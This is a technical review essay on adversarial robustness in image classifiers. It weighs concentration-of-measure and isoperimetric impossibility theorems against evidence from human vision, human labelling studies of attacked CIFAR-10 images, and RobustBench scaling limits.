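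On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8 steps out of 255, the best region grew from 5.9% of the test images to 18.1%. Attacks on a leading adversarially trained network succeeded 53% of the time at that budget. Because the network misclassified 12.7% of images even with no attacker present, Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search at a similar error rate and got 29%. Concentration could therefore account for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points. On MNIST, the gap was small, 8.3% against 10.7%, which suggests that the network was already close to the limit. They concluded that concentration of measure is not the sole cause of vulnerability. Either better classifiers are possible, or something else prevents people from training them.

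Any region the search finds gives only an upper limit on the unavoidable damage, because a better region may exist. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much better regions by using flat boundaries placed across directions in which the photographs vary a lot. On Gaussian data, where the right answer is 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%, whereas every region the boxes had found expanded to cover all the data. On CIFAR-10 at 8 steps, the expanded region shrank from 18.1% to 6.3%. They concluded that concentration is not an important factor in the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets, a stronger claim than the one from 2019.

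However, the L∞ results are less informative than they look, because static would pass the same test. If a classifier errs whenever one chosen colour value is above 0.95, it is wrong on 5% of static, and an attacker who can change each value by up to 8 steps can raise that only to 8.1%. The L2 results received less attention, but they show a real difference between photographs and static. The table gives the share of images in the error region before and after expansion. In the static column, the L∞ figures come from the one-value classifier and the L2 figures come from the expansion rule behind the cube theorem.

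| Budget on CIFAR-10 | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues | Static of the same size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞, 8 steps | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% | 5% → 8.1% or less |
| L∞, 16 steps | 5.3% → 28.8% | 5.2% → 7.3% | 5% → 11.3% or less |
| L2, 0.49 | 5.1% → 5.8% | – | 5% → at least 34% |
| L2, 0.98 | 5.1% → 6.6% | – | 5% → at least 79% |

The reason is again that neighbouring pixels are correlated. In static, pixel values vary independently, so their differences cancel out in any average, and the images vary by only about 0.29 in L2 distance along any direction. A budget of 0.98 is more than three times that. In photographs, many pixels become lighter or darker together, so some images are much brighter than others, and few lie near a boundary between bright and dark photographs. Guth and colleagues found another difference from static. The log probability of a photograph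 varies widely, from low values for dense textures to high values for images with large empty areas, whereas in the usual high-dimensional models it is almost the same for every example.

### The proof that robust classifiers can exist

When a theorem's condition fails, the theorem no longer rules out a robust classifier, but that doesn't show that one exists. Pal and colleagues give conditions under which one does. They also prove a theorem in the other direction, that a robust classifier implies a tightly packed class. The proof relies on how quickly volume shrinks in high dimensions. If images lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, removing an outer layer of thickness ε leaves (1 − ε)^n of the ball's volume, which is at most exp(−nε). For n = 150,528 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10^−654. An image is safe only if it lies deeper than ε inside the region with its label, so the safe images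 of a class must fit into what remains after such a layer is removed from that region. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about the volumes of sets, extends the argument from balls to regions of any shape.

Tight packing doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes could be packed into the same place. Pal and colleagues' stronger condition requires each class to have a core set that contains all but a share δ of its images, with at most a share γ of its images within 2ε of the other classes' cores. Under this condition, there is a classifier that an attacker with a budget of ε can defeat on at most a share δ + γ of images. If the cores are more than 2ε apart, for example, the classifier can give each core's label to everything within ε of it. These enlarged regions don't overlap, so the attacker can't change the label of an image that starts in its class's core.

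Their example uses the same sphere as the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a chosen point, with its images' distances from that point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 evenly covers the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 rises without limit towards the point, so the sphere theorem guarantees nothing. A flat cut at a distance of 0.1 from the point separates the classes perfectly. An attacker who can move each image by up to 0.01 can push a tenth of class 1 across the cut, but almost none of class 2, because in high dimensions nearly all of class 2 lies about 1.57 away from the point.

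The theorem shows that a robust classifier exists but provides no general method for finding one. The construction uses the core sets, which nobody has described for photographs. Pal and colleagues note that the theorem therefore does not affect the results on computational hardness. They build a working classifier for the special case where each class lies near a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and they test it mainly on MNIST. They acknowledge that real datasets may not have this structure.

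Whether photographs satisfy the stronger condition also depends on the distance between classes, which density estimates don't measure. Two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart, which is encouraging for a budget of 10. But the condition depends on the closest images of different classes, which could be much nearer to each other.

### The dimension of what a network calls a cat

If the data allow robust classifiers, the problem may lie in the networks. Salvatore and colleagues looked for it in the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. In most of their experiments, "confidently" means with a probability above 0.9. To sample the set, they start from random static and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that raises the probability of, say, "cat", clipping the pixel values to the range 0 to 1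 after each step, until the probability passes 0.9. Different starting images give different samples.

They then estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The first is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. It is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction, and equals the full number of dimensions if they vary equally in all of them. The second method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a d-dimensional set, the chance that the second-nearest neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the nearest is μ^(−d), so in high dimensions the two distances are almost equal. This method underestimates large dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so its figures for networks are lower bounds.

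| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | 20–24 |
| Standard ImageNet network (150,528 values) | over 130,000 | – |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | – |

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gave similar results. Its sets had a participation ratio above 135,000, and the set for a caption of random letters was as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

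Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of image space, so every image is close to every class. In a simplified model that replaces real classes with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises from very low to 3,072. They also tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and those sets were farther from random static. The paper calls the relation between robust accuracy and dimension a "clear negative correlation" but gives no coefficient. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. Nearly all the samples looked like static to a person, but in one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, samples from the lowest-dimensional classes (participation ratios of 80 to 140) were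 recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer.

The sampling method probably creates some of this correlation. Static varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. A tiny change to static is enough to make a fragile network confidently classify it as "cat", so the resulting samples are still almost pure static. Their high dimension is therefore partly another measure of how easily the network is fooled. Salvatore and colleagues checked that distances measured from photographs follow those measured from static, which supports the link with ordinary adversarial examples. But none of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension, so the study can't show that doing so would make a network robust.

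The comparison with people is even weaker. Salvatore and colleagues treat 10 to 20 as the dimension of human concepts, but they measured it on photographs from the datasets and tested no people. The photographs of cats in CIFAR-10 are a small part of what people would confidently call a cat, which also includes drawings, photographic negatives and photographs with some static added. If people are robust, the set of images they call a cat must have the full number of dimensions. Robustness to any change up to size ε means that the whole ball of radius ε around a cat photograph still looks like a cat, and that ball extends in all 3,072 directions. The participation ratio could still be low, because such small changes add little variance. A single figure is a poor summary even for photographs alone. Guth and colleagues found that the dimension around an image depends heavily on its content and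 on the size of the neighbourhood, and that some images have full-dimensional neighbourhoods of appreciable size.

### What human vision adds

Estimates of how tightly photographs are packed show that they break the density condition. These estimates don't depend on human perception, so the cube theorem would still not apply even if someone learned to fool every viewer with tiny perturbations. Human vision is only supporting evidence on this point.

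Human robustness matters more as evidence about conditions that are harder to measure. The studies of concentration used images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller. Prescott and colleagues' method needs a number of images proportional to n log n for a guaranteed estimate, where n is the number of input dimensions, so 224 × 224 photographs would require about 70 times as many images as CIFAR-10. The smooth generative model in the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues is also difficult to check, because estimates of its smoothness come from artificial image generators, which may not match real photographs. If people are robust on full-size photographs, their robustness is evidence about both conditions at a scale where we lack direct measurements.

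If people are robust to adversarial examples, they would also show that evolution and experience can produce a robust classifier. The density estimates and the existence proof can't show this. The concentration studies only define a robust classifier mathematically, as a rule that gives the true label everywhere outside a particular region and a wrong label inside it. Prescott and colleagues say that such a classifier may or may not be learnable.

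The measurements also depend partly on people. In the concentration studies, an attack succeeds only if the classifier's label differs from the true label of the changed image, and the true label of a photograph is whatever people see in it. The usual definition instead requires the classifier's label to stay the same as before the attack. Prescott and colleagues note that the two definitions match only if small perturbations never change the true label. The studies' low figures therefore show that a classifier's mistakes need not spread to nearby images. To conclude that its labels can also stay fixed under attack, one has to assume that people's labels do too.

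## Whether an impossibility theorem can cover people too

Photographs don't meet the cube theorem's density condition, but Dai and Gifford's theorem places no condition on photographs. It holds for any rule that labels all images of a given size, so it also holds for a person who labels them.

### The theorem and its proof

Dai and Gifford consider every image a file can hold. A 224 × 224 colour image with 256 levels per value has 256^150,528 possible versions, or roughly 10^362,500, and nearly all of them look like static. Each one counts equally in the theorem. A class is "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. As in the sphere theorem, at most one class can be too big to qualify. Dai and Gifford state the one-half limit in the abstract of the paper's conference version, *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*.

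The proof treats images as points in a graph, with a line joining two images if they differ in exactly one value. The number of steps between two images is then the number of values in which they differ (the L0 norm of the change). Sets in such a graph grow quickly. There are 512 black-and-white images of 3 × 3 pixels, for example, and 130 of them lie within three steps of any given one. A known isoperimetric result for these graphs limits how slowly a set of any shape can grow, and the proof uses it as follows:

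1. Call an image safe if every image within k steps of it has the same label.
2. Take the safe images of an interesting class and add everything within k steps. The added images also belong to the class, so the enlarged set still covers at most half of all images.
3. If k = 2 + c√150,528, a set that stays below half after k steps must have grown by a factor of more than e^(2c²)/2.
4. The safe images therefore make up less than 2e^(−2c²) of the class.

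Setting that share to 1% gives c = 1.63 and k ≈ 634. So at most 1% of the images in an interesting class withstand every change to 634 of their 150,528 values. If the attacker changes whole pixels instead, 367 of the 50,176 are enough.

The L2 bound comes from a separate argument. It turns each image into a small cell of the continuous cube, applies an isoperimetric inequality there and adds a term for rounding back to whole levels. The safe share is below 2e^(−c²/2) at a budget of c + 2√150,528/256. For a safe share below 1%, c is 3.26 and the rounding term is 3.03, so the budget is about 6.3. A change of about 4 steps out of 255 in every value has the same L2 length. Like the cube theorem, this argument is of little use for L∞, where its bound approaches 1.

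No general theorem could improve much on the L0 result. According to that theorem, no rule can protect half of an interesting class against changes to 325 values. The rule that labels images "dark" or "bright" by their average value protects at least half of its dark images against any change to 46 values.

### A person in a room

A person may give different answers to the same picture on different days, whereas a classifier can't. Dai and Gifford remove this difference with a thought experiment. A person sits in a room with a monitor that shows one image at a time, and gives each image one label from a list or leaves it unlabelled. A computer stores each answer and returns it if the image comes up again, without asking the person. Every image then has exactly one answer, and Dai and Gifford point out that someone could build this system.

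If a person would leave at least half of all possible images unlabelled, which is true if no label on the list suits static, then all the images they would label together form an "interesting class" in the theorem's sense. So for at least 99% of those images, some change with an L2 length of 6.3 or less produces an image that the person would leave unlabelled. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a change could make the person switch from one label to another, such as from cat to dog.

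Storing a person's answers also stores their mistakes in pressing keys. Each image has 150,528 × 255, or about 38 million, neighbours that differ from it in one value. Someone who pressed the wrong key once in a million images would mislabel about 38 of them. Nearly every photograph would then have an adversarial example one value away, for reasons unrelated to vision. The computer could instead show each image many times and store the most common answer. The theorem also covers that rule, so it doesn't depend on these mistakes.

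### Line drawings as small changes

Dai and Gifford suggest that line drawings are the small changes people are sensitive to. The number of pixels in a line across a picture grows in proportion to the picture's width, not its area, and so does the theorem's L0 budget. In their example, a thin drawing of a parachute is easy to see when laid over either a photograph or static. They conclude that most meaningful images owe their meaning to tiny fluctuations, and that a computer vision system aligned with human vision "ought not be robust to small perturbations". They suggest training vision systems on the small changes that people notice.

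The sizes are plausible for L0, since 367 pixels are enough to draw a thin circle 117 pixels across, about half the width of the image. Drawing this circle in black on a mid-grey background is a change of L2 size 16.6, far above the budget of 6.3. It fits the L2 budget only if the line differs from its background by at most 48 steps out of 255. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that line drawings can be large in L2 and leave open what the L2 result means for human vision.

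The parachute example also doesn't match the theorem, which shows that a small change can remove the label from most labelled images. The example instead adds a label to static, which is unlabelled, and the theorem guarantees nothing about unlabelled images because they fill more than half of the space. Drawing a parachute on a photograph wouldn't match the theorem either, because it doesn't erase what was there before.

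### Which images the theorem describes

The theorem's guarantee applies to a share of all possible images, and photographs are a vanishingly small fraction of those images. *WaveLLM* (Yu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compressed photographs losslessly to an average of 2.24 to 2.51 bits per colour value. At that rate, photographs would make up at most about one in 10^248,000 of all 224 × 224 images. Small photographs usually compress less well than large ones, but even at 4 bits per value the share would be one in 10^181,000.

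A single class of images fills just as small a fraction of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted one box per class around altered photographs of vegetable seeds. At 96 × 96 pixels, the average box filled about 10^−34,900 of the cube. More varied photographs would have widened the boxes, so the true volumes are probably larger, though still tiny.

Every photograph in the world could belong to the 1% of labelled images that the theorem leaves safe. The other 99% are probably pictures that people can only just recognise. A person still recognises a photograph after each of its 150,528 values has moved at random by up to 8 steps in either direction, and there are 17^150,528, or about 10^185,000, ways to move them. Heavier noise allows even more versions. If each image counts equally, most recognisable images presumably contain about as much noise as a viewer can see through, so it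 isn't surprising that a little more interference makes them unrecognisable.

A theorem that makes no claim about photographs in particular sets no conditions on them. Such a theorem can hold even if people are robust on photographs.

### Small changes that people can see

A perturbation can also be small in a norm and still be easy to see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, using a change with an L2 length of 19. A change of 22 turned a hermit crab into a strawberry. Random noise of the same length left both animals visible. A viewer who now answers "pineapple" has changed their label after a fairly small perturbation, but the new label is correct.

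Tramèr and colleagues tested such changes on people using 100 handwritten digits for each norm. For each digit, their algorithm looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing slight shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit. Changing about 20 pixels could turn a 3 into a 5. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of its range, the automated attack succeeded on 37% of images, and changes made by hand did so on 88%.

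They then tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed, on 87% of test images, to keep its correct answer under any change within this budget. It agreed with the human labellers on only 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee was valid, but it made the network keep its answer even when the digit had changed. A better measure of distance could in principle prevent this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always respects human labels is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program with such a measure could label any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

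These results support Dai and Gifford's advice for changes that alter what a picture shows, but they give no reason to want a system that is sensitive to changes people can't see.

Training a network to resist small changes doesn't give it human categories either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two adversarially trained networks labeled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The pairs came from four networks. Each matched people about half the time on pictures made with it, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one network in a pair can match any given answer. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with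 each other 81.3% of the time.

### What survives of the premise

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) still offers human vision as proof that robust classification is possible, saying it is "unaffected by small perturbations of its input". This is false if it means all images and all changes that are small in a norm. Dai and Gifford's theorem contradicts it for nearly all the images that people would label, and the pineapple example contradicts it for a photograph, with a change of L2 length 19.

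Neither the theorem nor the pineapple counts against a narrower premise, that for most photographs, no change within a stated budget makes people wrong about what the changed picture shows. This empirical claim is still strong enough to challenge a theorem that predicts errors near most photographs. It can't challenge a theorem that predicts only a change of label, unless the budget is also too small to change what the photograph shows.

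Even this version proves only that a robust classifier exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* constructs a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an accurate one is easy to learn. Yet on two-class data, any learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy, barely better than guessing.

### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Another argument that people have adversarial examples too starts from the mistakes people make on images with random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if a classifier makes such mistakes, we should also expect errors close to the original image.

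The argument is simplest when the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Suppose it lies at an L2 distance d from a photograph, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The noisy picture crosses the boundary if this part exceeds d, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is again the share of the bell curve below z. Solving for the distance gives

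d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The formula for this distance doesn't include the number of dimensions, n, but the length of the noise is about σ√n. That is 0.17 in three dimensions, 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image and 38.8 for a 224 × 224 image. For the 224 × 224 image, 1% of random changes of that length cause an error, and so does a well-chosen change about 167 times shorter.

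The same geometry explains why stability under small random changes is weak evidence of robustness. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that near a flat boundary, the share of random changes that alter the answer shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the boundary is 0.23 away from a 224 × 224 image, random noise with a total length of 1 crosses it less than once in 10^1,700 attempts, even though the noise is more than four times as long as the shortest change that would cross it.

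Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the line, with errors farther away than predicted, and an adversarially trained MNIST network didn't fit the pattern at all.

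The formula can fail badly when the boundary curves. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer for every picture within 38.96 of a 224 × 224 photograph and the wrong answer beyond that. At σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies lie between 38.6 and 39.0 from the photograph, and 1% of the copies lie beyond 38.96. The error rate is therefore the same as before, but the nearest error is now about 39 from the original photograph instead of 0.23. A viewer who fails only when the total amount of noise is too great might be like this classifier.

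Ford and colleagues also give a result that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is concentration of measure again, applied to the noise around a single image. The result does not directly apply to the clean photograph at the centre of the noisy copies.

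### What the argument predicts for people

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) apply the argument to people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They write that because people sometimes misclassify images, adversarial examples may be inevitable for people too, though not necessarily the same ones that fool networks. This claim has to be tentative because Ford and colleagues proved inevitability only for noisy images.

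People make mistakes in noise. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), their accuracy fell from 80.5% without noise to 75.1% at a noise width of 0.1, while that of VGG-16, a standard network, fell from 89.9% to 44.0%. Wichmann and Geirhos report that with much stronger noise, people still chose correctly among 16 categories 50–60% of the time, while every network they tested performed close to chance.

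Applied to even the smaller drop, the flat-boundary formula predicts that some change too small to notice would make a viewer misread a photograph. If a width of 0.1 means that each value moves by up to 0.1 in either direction, the standard deviation is 0.058. Suppose noise of that strength makes a viewer misread a particular photograph 5% of the time. The nearest error would then be only 0.095 away, the same distance as changing about 590 values by one step each, which nobody would notice.

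Nobody has ruled this out, because no one can search a person's errors as thoroughly as a network's. But the accuracy figures don't show that people have a 5% error rate on each photograph. A few difficult photographs could account for the whole drop. Some wrong answers are also lapses of attention, which would occur on any picture and don't correspond to a region of image space. The boundary may also curve, as in the example above.

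Applying the theorem about noisy copies to people would require a different measurement. Experimenters would have to make many noisy copies of one photograph, show each copy several times, and count the copies that viewers usually get wrong. The noise would also have to be Gaussian, which is hard to achieve because pixel values can't go below 0 or above 1. *SATBench* (2022) dealt with this by reducing the contrast of its images to 20% before adding noise, after checking that this had no significant effect on people's accuracy. If viewers usually got some of the copies wrong, the theorem would guarantee errors near most of the noisy copies.

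Those errors might not be obvious mistakes. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied networks on an artificial task in which the true border between the classes was known. The networks' ordinary mistakes tended to lie close to that border, on images that are hard for people too, whereas adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. If people's errors in noise are like the networks' ordinary mistakes, the nearest image to a noisy dog that people would misclassify may be one in which the dog is barely visible, and there may be no such image near a clear photograph of a dog.

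## What it means to fool a person

An experimenter can count a person's answer as an error only by comparing it with a right answer. For photographs, the right answer is usually a label that a person gave the picture, such as "dog". If the right label for an altered picture is also whatever people say it is, nobody can fool them, because any change that alters their answer also alters the right answer. Premise 3 of the argument from human vision, that people have no adversarial examples, is then true by definition. It would be true even if changing one pixel made people mistake a dog for a teapot, so it provides no evidence about real photographs.

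### Mistakes and visibility

Elsayed and colleagues avoid this trap by defining an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake. Many people take the term to mean an input on which a model departs from human judgement, and under that definition people couldn't have adversarial examples. Their comparison is a program that decides whether numbers are prime. We want the correct answer from it, whatever people say, and people in a hurry are probably bad at this task. (Given half a second, many would call 91 prime, but it is 7 × 13.)

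Some visual judgements can also be checked against an independent standard. If an illusion makes two equal lines look unequal, measuring them with a ruler shows that the viewer is wrong. There is no similar measurement for whether a picture shows a dog. Elsayed and colleagues add that an altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, which makes it hard to say what its true class is.

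They also reject the idea that the change in an adversarial example must be invisible. They argue that nobody could then make one for people, because a person who changes their answer has perceived something different. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects that most papers on the subject do limit the size of the change, and that fooling people is less surprising if they can see the change. An experimenter could enlarge it until people make the desired mistake. The objection is fair, so a claim to have fooled people needs a stated limit on the size of the change and a reason to think that the right answer stayed the same.

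### A dog that everyone calls a cat

Suppose someone alters a photograph of a dog until viewers say it shows a cat, even with unlimited time to look. There are at least four ways to decide whether they are wrong.

| Standard of truth | Right answer | Who is wrong | Can all unhurried viewers be wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label of the original image | Dog | Everyone who says "cat" | Yes |
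| Answer of an unhurried viewer | Cat | A hurried viewer who says "dog" | No |
| Answer of most viewers | Cat | The minority who say "dog" | No |
| Object in front of the camera | Dog | Everyone who says "cat" | Yes |

Elsayed and colleagues use the original image's label as the correct answer, and assume that their changes are too small to alter the true class. Without a limit on the size of the changes, an attacker could replace the whole picture with a photograph of a cat, and viewers who said "cat" would wrongly count as fooled.

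An unhurried viewer's answer is a good standard for judging hurried ones, and Elsayed and colleagues use it to check their assumption. Their pictures generally didn't change the answers of people with no time limit, so the researchers conclude that they fooled the people who had only a moment to look. The same check can't show that an unhurried viewer is wrong. The researchers say that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better way to establish the correct answer than asking people to look.

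If a majority vote decides the correct label, individual viewers can be wrong but the majority can't. The label also depends on the threshold. If 60% of viewers say "cat" when shown an altered picture, the picture is a cat under a simple majority, but it has no new label under the 70% rule that Tramèr and colleagues used for altered digits.

Another standard for the correct answer is the object that was in front of the camera, which usually but not always matches the original label. Under this standard alone, everyone can be wrong about an unaltered photograph, as when a husky looks so much like a wolf that everyone labels it "wolf". It is the natural standard when a picture is used as evidence of what was there. It doesn't apply to a drawing or a computer-generated image, and it has the same problem as the original label once the attacker has replaced most of the picture.

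Elsayed and colleagues show a real example of this case, a photograph of a cat that already looked a little like a dog. Changes of only 8 steps out of 255 made it look more like one, and with larger changes the resemblance is obvious even to someone who looks for a long time. They left this picture out of their experiment, and it is weak evidence about typical photographs, but whether such a picture counts as fooling a person depends on which standard is applied.

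When viewers call an altered picture of a dog a cat, showing them the original beside it might help determine whether they were fooled. Viewers who then say "that's the same dog with something done to it" have taken back their answer, so they were wrong by their own standards. Those who still see a cat are probably describing the altered picture correctly.

### Three definitions of adversarial risk

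The mathematical definitions in the literature disagree in the same way. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort them by what each one compares with the classifier's answer on the changed image. Here x is the original image, x′ is the changed one, h is the classifier's answer and c is the truth.

| Definition | x′ is a successful attack if | A judge whose own answers are the truth |
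| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Can be fooled |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | Can be fooled |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Immune |

Under each definition, the adversarial risk at a budget r is the probability that a random image has a successful x′ within distance r. The robustness is the average distance from an image to the nearest successful x′. The definitions agree if the classifier labels the original image correctly and small changes never alter the correct label, but Diochnos and colleagues stress that neither condition holds in general.

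When human answers define the truth, h and c are the same function for a human judge. The error-region risk is then zero at every budget, and the robustness is infinite. The other two definitions become identical, and both still count any change of answer as a success for the attacker.

Diochnos and colleagues compare the definitions on the simple task of deciding whether certain switches in a long row are all on. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" whenever two particular switches are on, but a classifier outputs "yes" only if those two and 98 others are all on. For a random row, an attacker must flip about 50 switches to change the classifier's answer, so it looks very robust under the prediction-change definition. But the classifier is wrong whenever the two important switches are on and any of the other 98 is off. An attacker can reach such a row with one flip on average, which changes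 the correct answer to "yes" while the classifier's answer stays "no".

The choice of definition also decides which theorems apply to people. If a person's judgment defines the correct label, that person makes no errors. Theorems that assume a classifier makes some errors therefore don't apply to that person, who can't be a counterexample to them. Diochnos and colleagues prove one such theorem for random black-and-white images. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of such images with 10,000 pixels, changing about 117 pixels is enough to raise its error rate to 50%.

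The theorems by Fawzi and colleagues and by Shafahi and colleagues do not assume that a classifier makes errors, so they can apply even to a judge who makes none. Anyone who cites human vision against these theorems has to show that people's answers stay the same when an image changes slightly.

### People who labelled attacked photographs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran into this problem while investigating why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays so low. They trained a network that correctly labelled 7,371 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, when each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Three members of the research team then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. They worked at their convenience over several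 days, choosing among the ten classes and marking each answer as high or low confidence. Afterwards they labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose AI model, also labelled the attacked images.

People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and every labeller's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would have been right on all 7,371 images that the network got right, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the full attacked test set. That implies an accuracy of about 64% on the 2,629 images people actually labelled, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

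Bartoldson and colleagues call an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, about 280 images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. The researchers call these images deceptive and describe some of them as clear depictions of the wrong class. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object.

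Whether people were fooled on the 280 images depends on which label counts as correct. If the original label does, most people misread these images after changes of at most 8 steps, even with no time limit, and premise 3 is false for those images. Bartoldson and colleagues prefer to accept the answer most viewers gave, which means that the attack turned a horse into something else and the people were right. They propose removing such invalid images from the benchmark. Doing so raises estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, but part of that rise is automatic because the rule removes the images on which people did badly.

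The estimate of 90% is rough in other ways too. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels, and people also misread more than a tenth of the clean versions, so three or four in ten of their errors would probably have happened without an attack. The labellers had already seen the attacked version of each image when they labelled the clean one, which may have helped them. Most importantly, the attacks targeted the network. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their figure doesn't show how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them, so it is better read as an upper limit.

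### The record and the ceiling

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended networks, still ranks the network from this study first on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A modified version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack. An ordinary network on the same list classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The best-known defended network from 2018 scores 44.04%, so the record has risen by about 30 points since the theorems appeared.

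The leaderboard has barely changed lately. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed its 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks for this budget and found that the newest dated from 2024. The ten most robust averaged 5.85 points lower accuracy on clean images than the best ordinary network.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that the record can't go much above 90%. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial training data and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a network does:

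loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the size of the network, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms approach zero, leaving a loss of E. With perfect artificial images, E is estimated at 0.48. The rule for converting loss to accuracy is 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, so accuracy is limited to 89.8%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

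I wouldn't put much weight on the striking match between this limit and the human figure. A second fitted formula gives an E of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a limit of 87%. Both limits also come from extrapolating far beyond any existing network. The human figure comes from attacks on one network, and attacks on a better network would produce different altered images.

The labelling results support the narrower conclusion that a network that answered exactly as people do would score only about 90% on these attacked images, because the benchmark compares its answers with the original labels. A network could score higher by still answering "horse" when people no longer see a horse, so this ceiling applies only to networks that answer as people do. It doesn't prove that no classifier could pass the benchmark. It also doesn't explain most of the errors made by the best current network,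 since 1,902 of the 2,629 images it got wrong still passed the test for validity.

### When the image changes and the answer doesn't

A network that keeps outputting "horse" in this way makes the opposite of the usual error. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes an attack that produces this error on purpose. The attack searches for an image at *least* a given L2 distance from the original to which the network still gives the original's correct label. At each step, it changes the image to make that label more probable, then moves the image farther away if it is too close to the original.

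On CIFAR-10, the network kept the original label for every image with nearly complete confidence, even when the picture had become coloured noise. In a pilot, five people labelled such images, with "cannot tell" as an option. The noise column gives their accuracy on images with random noise of the same L2 length.

| L2 length of the change | Network | People | People, random noise | "Cannot tell" (attacked images) |
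| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% | 37% |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% | 83% |

The pilot is very small, with 12 to 40 judgements behind each figure for attacked images, but the gap at the larger sizes is too big to be due to chance. People did about as badly with random noise, so the attack doesn't seem to have any special effect on them. Oddly, the network is unaffected.

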